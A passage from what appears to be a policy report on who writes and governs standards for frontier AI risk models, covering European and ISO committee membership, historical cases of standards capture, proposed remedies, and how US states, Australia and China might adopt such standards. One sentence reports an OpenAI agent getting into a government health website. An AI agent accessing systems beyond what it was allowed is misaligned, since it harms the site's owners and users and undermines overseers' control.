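| SAFA | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Nothing yet |

Only IEEE would give an individual their own vote. To take part in SC 42 or JTC 21, they would have to go through their country's standards body.

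That national route also has barriers. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC. She calls this route "a business-oriented model", in which an organisation pays its national body a membership fee and can then ask to join the delegation. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. One participant from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents.

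National bodies don't always make newcomers welcome, either. The European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) found that eight of 14 respondents to a July 2024 survey had no contact person for small firms, societal groups or academics. Alejandro Moledo of the European Disability Forum told a hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, that unequal access was a problem "particularly at national level", according to the EESC's *Expert hearing*.

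### A voice without a vote

EU law tries to make up for this by guaranteeing four interests a place in European standards work. The "Annex III organisations", named after the annex that sets the criteria for them, are ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment, the trade union confederation ETUC for workers, and Small Business Standards for small firms. They can argue in the working groups, but only national bodies vote on the finished text.

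EU grants cover most of their costs. The European Commission puts the average yearly grants at €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS, €366,000 for ETUC and €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. The total, about €4.2 million, must cover their work on every subject on which Europe writes standards, from toys to AI.

The four have influence despite having no vote. Small Business Standards convenes the working group that is writing the risk-management standard, and ANEC has experts in all the working groups. ETUC and Small Business Standards also persuaded JTC 21 to create a task group on inclusiveness in January 2023. The group meets monthly, with a chair from ETUC and a co-chair from ANEC, and publishes a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. In 2025 it surveyed the committee's members and proposed ways to widen participation. It can recommend changes, but the national bodies still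 choose the experts.

A working group settles most questions by discussion, so one well-prepared person can change a clause. The difficulty comes later, when national bodies vote on the text and the four organisations can no longer argue for it in the working group. None of the four specialises in catastrophic harm, which matters for risk models, so our biosecurity researcher would have to persuade one of them to send her or go back to her national body.

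### Who sits on JTC 21?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled one. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others whom colleagues had described as members, and checked speakers' biographies. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities or think tanks and 13 for civil-society groups. Companies and consultancies together made up 55%.

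The method depends on what people say about themselves, and the investigators could not confirm every membership. The Commission told them that more than 200 experts took part, so at least 57 were missing from the count. Consultants looking for clients have more reason than civil servants to advertise a committee seat, though the investigators saw no reason to suspect a bias. With exactly 200 members, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on how many of the missing people worked for one.

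The Commission, by contrast, told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" supply more than half of the experts, according to the task group's survey. CEN-CENELEC keeps the results on its internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many members answered or who counted as independent. The two claims may not conflict, because the industry share of the Observatory's sample falls from 55% to 38% if its 24 consultants count as independent. The dispute could depend on whom the consultants work for, which they don't have to declare publicly.

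Neither figure shows how many members come from the companies that a standard on frontier risk models would bind. The Observatory identified four current Microsoft employees, two from Amazon and at least one from Google, together about 5% of its sample. It mentions nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. More than half of the corporate members worked for European firms, many of which make products such as medical devices. By headcount, frontier AI developers made up far less than a third of the committee.

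A large company can gain influence without holding many seats on the committee itself. If it has offices in several countries, it can join the national body in each and help settle several national positions. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation must present the position that the national committee agreed. Much of this evidence comes from unnamed interviewees, and the publisher is a critic of the industry.

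Evidence on mirror committees is firmer because some national bodies publish their members. The British committee on AI had 89 members, more than half of them from industry and two from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry, and in France, civil society made up 4% of the committee. An officer on one such committee said about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text.

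So far, AI companies have not always got the text they wanted. According to an expert who sat on both committees, American technology firms pushed JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality-management standard, and the dispute delayed work by more than a year. JTC 21 wrote its own standard, and the Commission judged the ISO document unsuitable. The Commission's presence probably helped JTC 21 resist, and a committee without a regulator might have given way.

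### What the Ombudsman has found so far

In July 2025 the Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that private bodies were secretly writing rules with legal effect, and that large technology companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission said it had no record of the experts' employers. CEN-CENELEC's platform lists only the national body that appointed each person, and a code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The Commission added that the EU court's 2024 ruling on free access to harmonised standards didn't cover drafts and minutes, because they have no legal effect.

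As of mid-October 2026, the inquiry by Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was still open, and she had issued no preliminary assessment. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she credited the Commission with explaining its monitoring and its efforts on inclusiveness, but said that important questions about transparency remained. She asked for a meeting before 16 June on whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness. The public still can't find out who negotiated the first JTC 21 standard, which companies can now rely on in law.

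### Four committees that lost control

Headcounts show who could dominate a committee, but in three of four older cases where someone did, the numbers on the committee had little to do with it.

In ASME v. Hydrolevel, two officers of a standards subcommittee were able to use ASME's authority against one company's competitor. McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. A small rival, Hydrolevel, sold one with a time delay, and in 1971 it won over an important customer. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the boiler code. He and colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking ASME whether the code allowed such a delay. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted the reply that went out on ASME's letterhead.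 McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then told customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the code.

ASME had a balanced committee, but an "unofficial" interpretation could bypass it. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law for what its volunteers did in its name, even though it had gained nothing. ASME afterwards required at least five people to review an interpretation. An AI standard would face the same danger. If it requires "outside" review of a risk model, a company might ask whether an auditor it has paid for years qualifies, and the answer could matter more than the wording of the requirement.

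Allied Tube v. Indian Head was about recruiting voters. Indian Head made plastic pipe for electrical wiring, and in 1980 it asked the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) to allow the product in its electrical code, which many American states and cities adopt as law. An expert panel agreed. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel pipe, and its allies then signed up 230 new members, paid their fees and sent them to the annual meeting. Group leaders directed the voting with walkie-talkies and hand signals. Members rejected plastic pipe by 394 votes to 390.

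The association's board turned down an appeal because the steel companies had circumvented the rules without breaking them. The rules wrongly assumed that people who join a technical body have a technical interest in its work. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the companies could still be liable under antitrust law, because those with an economic interest in the outcome may not bias the process by packing it with their supporters. NFPA members must now have belonged for 180 days before they can vote on standards at such a meeting, which would have prevented the recruits from voting.

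The vote on Microsoft's document format, Office Open XML, shows how companies can try to influence a body whose members are countries. The industry association Ecma submitted the text, some 6,000 pages long, to ISO/IEC's fast track. In the weeks before the first ballot closed in September 2007, the number of participating countries rose from 30 to 41. Sweden's committee approved the text after more than 20 companies, mostly Microsoft partners, joined around the day of the vote. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part, and said it had withdrawn the offer. The Swedish standards body annulled the result because one member had voted twice, and Sweden abstained in the ISO/IEC ballot.

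The proposal failed that ballot. Of the 32 participating countries that voted yes or no, 17 (53%) voted in favour, short of the required two-thirds. It passed in the spring of 2008 with 24 of 32, after countries changed their votes. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success. The national committees failed as a safeguard. Each country's vote was supposed to reflect a balance of interests at home, but nobody outside checked that it did. Less has been fixed since than in the other cases, and each national body still decides for itself how to weigh the interests at home.

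In the fourth case the pressure came from a government. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, relied on two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Anyone who knew the number d for which P = d × Q could use a short stretch of output to work out the generator's next internal state and predict everything after it. NIST printed the two points without explaining where Q came from. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out the possible trapdoor in 2007, but the method stayed in the standard for years.

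In 2013 the New York Times reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had written Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers in a NIST standard, and had become the standard's "sole editor". Public comment failed because NIST relied on an agency that had both the best expertise and an interest in weak encryption. Consensus voting also failed, as ISO/IEC had approved the method too. NIST told users to stop using it, removed it in 2015 and issued new principles on openness for its cryptographic work. If a standard for risk models supplied a default value for, say, the number of attacks that go unreported, whoever chose the number could similarly tilt every estimate that used it, so the standard should say where each default comes from.

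### Keeping the cap and losing the vote

ANSI's one-third cap would not have stopped any of these four by itself. It can also fail during ordinary committee work. The following example uses invented numbers for a 30-seat committee on AI risk models whose members all follow the rule.

| Interest category | Seats | Depend on AI developers | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 10 | 10 | 0 |
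| Consultants and auditors | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Universities | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Non-profit groups | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Government | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 18 | 12 |

No category holds more than ten seats. But four consultants earn most of their fees from AI developers, three professors run laboratories that rely on grants and free computing time from developers, and one non-profit depends on a developer's donation.

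The biosecurity researcher's clause, which requires outside review of every risk model, needs 20 of the 30 votes and gets 12. The chair then offers a softer version, under which a company "should consider" outside review. The other 18 members support it, and two independent members join them because they think a weak clause is better than none. It passes with exactly 20 votes and is recorded as the consensus of a balanced committee.

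People who take a company's money don't always vote with it, but the developers in this example don't need all of them to. If the ten developers vote together, they can block a clause with the vote of one dependent consultant, and pass anything they like with the votes of ten dependent members.

ANSI's rules on sponsors would solve part of this problem. The four consultants should count as developers, which would put that group four seats over the cap. The professors are harder to classify, because a university employs them and the grant may pay only for their students. ANS's practice of grouping consultants with their clients doesn't settle where the professors belong. Even if the committee replaced all eight dependent members with independent ones, the clause would pass with no votes to spare. A cap of a quarter of the seats would leave the developers seven and let the clause pass even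 if it lost three supporters.

### Would excluding the companies help?

The simplest way to prevent capture is to keep the companies out, but the European Commission refused when the Observatory asked it to apply the conflict-of-interest rules of its own expert groups. The Commission said those rules would bar anyone who works for an AI provider, and the committee would lose technical expertise that it needs.

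Barring AI companies from JTC 21 also may not end their influence on European standards, because they could put their effort into SC 42, whose texts Europe often adopts. Help Net Security's *EU cybersecurity standards are at risk if supplier ban passes* (2026) reports that ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, made a similar argument about the Commission's plan to bar "high-risk" suppliers from European work on cybersecurity standards. ETSI said a barred supplier could still help write the international versions. It cited the 2019 US restrictions on certain companies' participation in 5G standards, which the US government later softened.

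AI companies' expertise is a strong reason to let them help draft the standard, but a weak reason to give them a vote. Drafters need someone who has seen a safeguard fail or a test score mislead. Voting on whether outsiders must review a risk model doesn't require that experience, and the companies have a clear interest in the outcome. Europe already lets trade unions and consumers speak but not vote. Giving frontier AI developers the same status would keep their knowledge available to the committee. An American committee couldn't do this under ANSI's openness rule, so a better option there is a lower cap on the companies' share of the committee that also counts members who depend on them.

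### Which remedies would work?

Requiring members to declare their funding would do the most to prevent a committee like the invented one, but only if the declarations have consequences. In Hydrolevel, ASME could easily find out where its vice-chairman worked, but it had no rule to keep him and his allies away from a question about a competitor. For AI, declarations should cover clients, grants, free computing time and shares, since many of the best independent evaluators used to work for the companies and may still own part of them. The committee should then use the declarations to assign members to categories and decide who steps aside.

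Paid seats for civil society would cost little compared with what they protect. If a committee paid our researcher and four others €60,000 a year each for half their time, plus €10,000 each for travel, the bill would be €350,000 a year, slightly less than ETUC's current grant. The money would have to come from outside the industry, for the same reasons that apply to the secretariat. The people who took the seats would lack experience at first and need help with the procedures, but each would fill a seat that a developer's consultant could otherwise take.

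The Commission's October 2026 proposal moves slightly in this direction. The Brussels Times reports that it would strengthen standards bodies' duties to include civil society and academia, and introduce new transparency rules. According to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026), the duty to cut the cost of taking part applies to small firms, so a charity would apparently still pay.

Individual membership is the main attraction of the IEEE model, but it looks weaker after Allied Tube, because a company can recruit voters to a body that lets anyone vote. IEEE has a partial defence: it can count the votes of people affiliated with a dominant party as one, which would have reduced the votes of Allied's recruits to one. The rule works only if someone notices the affiliation, so individual voting needs declarations of affiliation and a waiting period before new members can vote. Individual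 voting still leaves an employee freer to disagree with her employer.

Publishing individual votes would reduce that freedom, because an AI company would see that its researcher had voted for outside review. A committee could instead publish totals for each category and the reasons for every objection, without names. In the invented case, readers would see that most consultants had voted with the developers, and could ask why. For SC 42 and JTC 21, it is more useful to publish who sits on each mirror committee and how the committee reached its position. Sweden's late joiners became known because people there could see who had turned up.

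Regulators have both the best and the worst record of the five. JTC 21 has seven Commission officials as non-voting observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts for the AI Act and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope. Hennessy and Mügge argue in *European standardization in flux* that the EU has many ways to steer standards bodies, from funding them to withdrawing their authority, and that using these could damage the legitimacy of European standards. Dual_EC_DRBG is the extreme example of the damage they warn about. Officials can catch weak clauses by commenting in writing that everyone can read. No agency should edit the text alone, especially the NSA, which now tests frontier AI models and would be an obvious source of advice on cyberattacks.

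## Whose standard would regulators and other countries accept?

Even a perfectly balanced committee can't make anyone use its standard. Lawmakers can require companies to follow it, or a regulator can accept it as proof of compliance, as the NRC does through Regulatory Guide 1.200 and the European Commission does through the presumption of conformity. Courts can treat it as evidence that a company took reasonable care, and customers and insurers can write it into contracts. Governments don't choose freely among standards bodies, though, because trade law and American federal law both favour some over others.

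### What counts as an international standard

Most countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits the product rules they can make. If a relevant international standard exists, a government must base its rule on it, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's goal. A rule that follows the standard and serves a recognised goal, such as safety, is presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily.

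A dispute about canned fish shows how much force this can give a voluntary standard. EU law reserved the name "sardines" for one species, found mainly in European waters. Peru, which exports a related Pacific species, relied on an international food standard that allowed the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's appeals body ruled for Peru in 2002, and the EU changed its law.

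The agreement doesn't list the bodies whose standards qualify. In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees it adopted six principles for developing international standards:

- Transparency: people in every member country can see the work programme and the proposals, and have time to comment in writing.
- Openness: the relevant bodies of every WTO member can join without discrimination and take part at every stage.
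- Impartiality and consensus: the procedure doesn't favour particular suppliers, countries or regions, and it tries to reconcile conflicting views.
- Effectiveness and relevance: the standard responds to regulators' needs and to new science without distorting competition.
- Coherence: the body avoids duplicating the work of other international bodies.
- Development dimension: the body helps developing countries take part.

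The appeals body applied the openness principle in a 2012 case. Mexico had argued that American rules for labelling tuna "dolphin-safe" should follow the definition in an international agreement on protecting dolphins. The appeals body rejected the argument because countries could join that agreement only by invitation.

The companies' bodies would fail the same test, since no country can join SAFA or the Frontier Model Forum. INCITS is a national committee, so its text would become international only if ANSI took it to SC 42 and other countries approved it. JTC 21 is open only to national bodies in and around Europe, though EU law gives its standards effect inside the EU. If SC 42 published a standard for risk models and the EU then required a different one for products, the EU might have to defend its choice. It would probably repeat the Commission's argument that ISO's definition of risk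 protects organisations, when the law is meant to protect people.

SC 42 comes closest to meeting all six principles, because any WTO member's standards body can apply to join through ISO or the IEC. It is weakest on effectiveness and relevance, because it works slowly and has too few frontier AI specialists. Cost is another problem. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* points out that ISO and the IEC earn money by selling their standards, so most are behind a paywall.

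Governments disagree about whether IEEE's standards count as international. The United States judges a standards body by its procedure, so a society that follows the six principles can write international standards wherever it has its headquarters. The EU's regulation on standardisation names only three international bodies: ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union. The AI Office has to decide what "international standards" means in the recitals of the Code of Practice. If it uses the regulation's definition, an IEEE standard on risk models would not count. IEEE can get around this by having ISO and the IEC adopt its text, as they did with IEEE 7000, which became a joint ISO/IEC/IEEE standard in 2022.

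Trade law puts less pressure on countries to adopt an international standard for AI than one for fish. The agreement covers goods, such as a medical device that contains a frontier model, and the EU notified other members of its draft AI Act under it in 2021. But most people use frontier models over the internet, which probably makes them services. Under the WTO's separate agreement on services, international standards only have to be taken into account when judging certain national rules. Enforcement is also uncertain, because the appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019 and a government that loses a case can stall the ruling by appealing. The six principles are therefore more useful to a standards body as an argument for its legitimacy than as a way to force countries to adopt its text.

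### The American preference for consensus standards

Under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, federal agencies must use standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard must give its reasons to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, defines a consensus body by its openness, balance, due process, appeals process and consensus.

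IEEE, INCITS and ASME fit that definition, since ANSI accredits them as standards developers on much the same grounds. NIST and the Frontier Model Forum don't fit it. Agencies may still use industry documents, such as the Forum's reports, but the law gives those documents no preference.

For now, the act applies to little, because no federal agency licenses frontier models. Purchasing is the main exception. An agency that buys a frontier model to run part of its network could require the supplier's risk model to meet a consensus standard, if one existed. The White House accord doesn't change this, because it relies on the companies' promises and gives no agency a rule to apply. The act also binds only federal agencies, so states can adopt anyone's standards or write their own.

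### Rules that need something to audit against

U.S. states and foreign governments have moved faster than the federal government. The table compares how six measures, as of early December 2026, would treat a standard written by an outside body.

| Measure | Status | Place for an outside standard |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | Law; criteria for auditors due by January 2028 | The state must consider existing standards; courts may weigh an audit that follows one |
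| California's AB 1405 | Law; registry of auditors due by January 2029 | Auditors must follow widely recognised standards if appropriate ones exist |
| California's November recommendations | Not binding | The state sets the baseline and refers to national and international standards |
| Illinois's audits | Start in 2028 | Not clear from published summaries |
| Australia's plan | No draft law yet | The government promises to update its rules as global standards evolve |
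| Anthropic's federal bill | Private draft | Not clear, but federal agencies must prefer consensus standards |

SB 813 creates a class of approved auditors called independent verification organisations. The bill text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for approving them and to consider standards that national and international bodies have published. The agency must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts to help identify standards. Nobody has to hire one of these auditors. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary and says the law takes effect on 1 January.

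Companies might still pay for an audit because it could help them in court. If criminals used a frontier model to shut down a hospital with ransomware, the hospital might sue the developer. Under an early version of the bill, certification would have been a defence against liability. A later version would have presumed that a certified developer took reasonable care, leaving the hospital to prove otherwise. In the law as passed, an audit to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could show that an auditor had checked its risk model, and the hospital could reply that the standard let the developer ignore unreported attacks.

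BSA, the software industry's trade association, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted California to build on the work of bodies such as ISO and IEEE instead of writing its own standards, because AI companies operate across borders. In a letter to McNerney, BSA (2026) welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed a state commission and the instruction to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The California Assembly had analysed an earlier version that still included the commission. BSA also objected that the bill doesn't specify who identifies a standard or by what criteria, although the choice could matter in a lawsuit.

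That last objection is a good one, and the law as passed doesn't address it. The advice to rely on international bodies is harder to follow for risk models, because neither ISO nor IEEE has a standard for them. A state that waited for one could leave its auditors without criteria for several years.

AB 1405 is the most direct way for an outside standard to become part of an auditor's work. From January 2029, only registered auditors may offer AI audits that check compliance with California law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), each auditor must list the standards it applies, such as those from ISO or NIST, and must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones are available. Without a standard on risk models, an auditor could accept either analyst A's estimate or analyst B's. Once an appropriate standard became widely recognised, auditors would have to use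 it, with no further vote by the legislature. An industry code might also qualify, since the law doesn't require a consensus standard.

Both laws define the audits they cover as checks on a company's internal controls, processes or systems. An auditor would examine the risk model only if state law made that necessary. SB 53 could do so, because the 2025 law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a framework relied on a risk model, an auditor could ask whether the company had built the model as promised. SB 53 also requires the framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, so every large developer would have to explain what it did with a new standard.

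In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. Four outside experts advised on the report, including Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under President Biden. The proposal would restore the state-written standards that the legislature dropped from SB 813 in August.

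An outside body could still supply much of the text of California's standards. They would refer to national and international standards, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Licensed auditors would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could therefore require every developer to estimate severe risks, and it could name a consensus standard for the method. It might also assign auditors to companies, which would give auditors less reason to please the firms they check.

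Newsom's AI safety recommendations need the legislature's approval. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January. Newsom has also asked Congress to adopt the framework, or at least treat it as a minimum. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with twelve co-signatories, says California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. If California named a standard, developers that sell worldwide would have a reason to use it in all their markets.

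The lawyer Jonathan Tam of Baker McKenzie writes in *United States* that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 and that New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's audits are compliance audits, so an auditor will first ask whether a company met its legal duties. If those duties leave the method of risk assessment open, as California's do, the auditor will face the same gap a year before California's registry opens.

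On 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, the Australian government said it would legislate six duties for frontier AI companies, including identifying and managing serious risks, allowing independent evaluation and responding to updated standards. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a new regulator would enforce the duties, while the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise and oversight as global standards evolved. The government calls the duties the "Australian AI Standards", but they would be legal rules, not consensus standards. As a small market, Australia has good reason to borrow a method for the risk assessments, and the plan seems to allow this. The plan doesn't define serious risk or set a start date.

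Anthropic's draft bill could shift the demand for a standard from the states to the federal government. Baker Botts notes that the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so it might displace parts of the California and Illinois rules. The framework on which Anthropic based the bill would cover only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. If the Department of Commerce then needed a standard for judging the evaluators registered with it, the 1995 act would steer it towards a consensus standard, and NIST, which is part of the department, could help to choose one.

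Two other proposals call for federal minimum standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, wants the government to hold each developer's safety framework to minimum standards that "define adequacy", according to Rocco's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*. This is close to what a risk-model standard would do. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum benchmarks and assign them to companies. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent, which makes private auditors under government oversight more useful. By the same reasoning, a private consensus standard would be safer from changes of administration than a standard written by an agency.

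### Would China and Europe accept the same author?

China is a participating member of SC 42 and has one vote, as does the United States. ANSI runs the committee's secretariat, and the committee held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for standards work through ISO, the IEC and the ITU, the three bodies that EU law recognises.

China is also building its own standards. In December 2024 its industry ministry announced an AI standards committee with members from universities and companies such as Baidu. The committee's subjects include large language models and risk assessment. Chinese standards bodies have also drafted tests that a generative model must pass before its developer can register it. China could therefore vote for an SC 42 standard on risk models and still apply a different method at home, particularly to risks that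 its government cares about more than others do, such as political content.

The American industry bodies would have more trouble gaining China's trust. All six companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum or joined it by May 2024 are American, as are SAFA's three founders. Chinese developers release powerful models that anyone can download, so a standard they ignored would leave out a large part of the risk. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes a mechanism to connect national and international frontier standards, with common measurements and incident reports, but also calls for the United States to lead. Other countries might accept American leadership in drafting but would be less likely to accept an American veto.

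IEEE accepts Chinese members but is subject to American law. After the US government restricted exports to Huawei in May 2019, IEEE barred the company's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It lifted the ban within days, after the government clarified the rules. IEEE had not removed Huawei from its standards work, but the episode gave Chinese engineers a reason to prefer a body based in Geneva.

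The ITU, which is based in Geneva like ISO and the IEC, is a poor alternative to them. Its members are governments, which gives it wide formal legitimacy, but critics cited in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* say its weak procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals. Several large American companies have stopped taking part in the ITU.

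In September 2026, after a summit between the US and Chinese presidents, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel can work without an agreed method for estimating risk, because each side only has to report what happened. Shared incident records would still help analysts everywhere estimate the number of attempts, the input that A and B disputed first.

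### Could safety institutes write it together?

Governments could also skip the existing bodies and have their AI safety institutes write the standard. The 2024 paper on the institutes' role considers this option and argues that the institutes are well placed to contribute because they combine technical staff with government authority, already work with one another, and can bring together their countries' AI specialists. It rates three groupings of countries on responsiveness (how fast the group could write and revise a standard), legitimacy (whether other countries and affected groups would trust the result) and expertise.

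| Grouping | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration: ten countries and the EU | High | Low | High |
| The United States and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High |
| The full membership of SC 42 | Low | High | Low |

The Seoul signatories include Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The paper considers the signatories best suited to agree on safety thresholds and tests because they share many values, and suggests that they could later submit their standards to SC 42. It proposes that the United States and China start with incident response plans, which would build trust. In SC 42, an institute could only advise its national body or have one of its experts nominated. The paper warns that general standards bodies without deep AI knowledge might fall under industry influence,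 and suggests that advice from the institutes could prevent this.

The paper's ratings are its own judgements, and some are hard to reconcile with its text. It rates the Seoul group's legitimacy low, but says that leaving out other countries might "slightly decrease" that legitimacy. It rates the legitimacy of the United States and China medium, although they would probably negotiate behind closed doors, without industry, civil society or most of the world. The paper's reason is that a standard backed by the two largest AI powers would spread. Its spread would show influence more than consent, and a country that adopted the standard under pressure might not enforce it.

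Since 2024 the Seoul group has gained institutes, including Australia's, but its members agree less on their aims. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and both have since dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. The American centre's work on standards now includes promoting American leadership, which makes a jointly owned standard less likely.

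China had no formal equivalent of a safety institute in 2024, but in February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, so the other institutes now have a counterpart to work with. The incident channel is close to the starting point the paper suggested for the two powers, although governments set it up through diplomacy rather than through their institutes.

SC 42 grew from 39 participating members in August 2024 to 45 in 2025, but its relations with the institutes still looked weak to Roberts and Ziosi. Singapore's proposal of a testing standard in April 2026 suggests one way to strengthen them. A country with its own institute can bring a method to the committee for the others to vote on.
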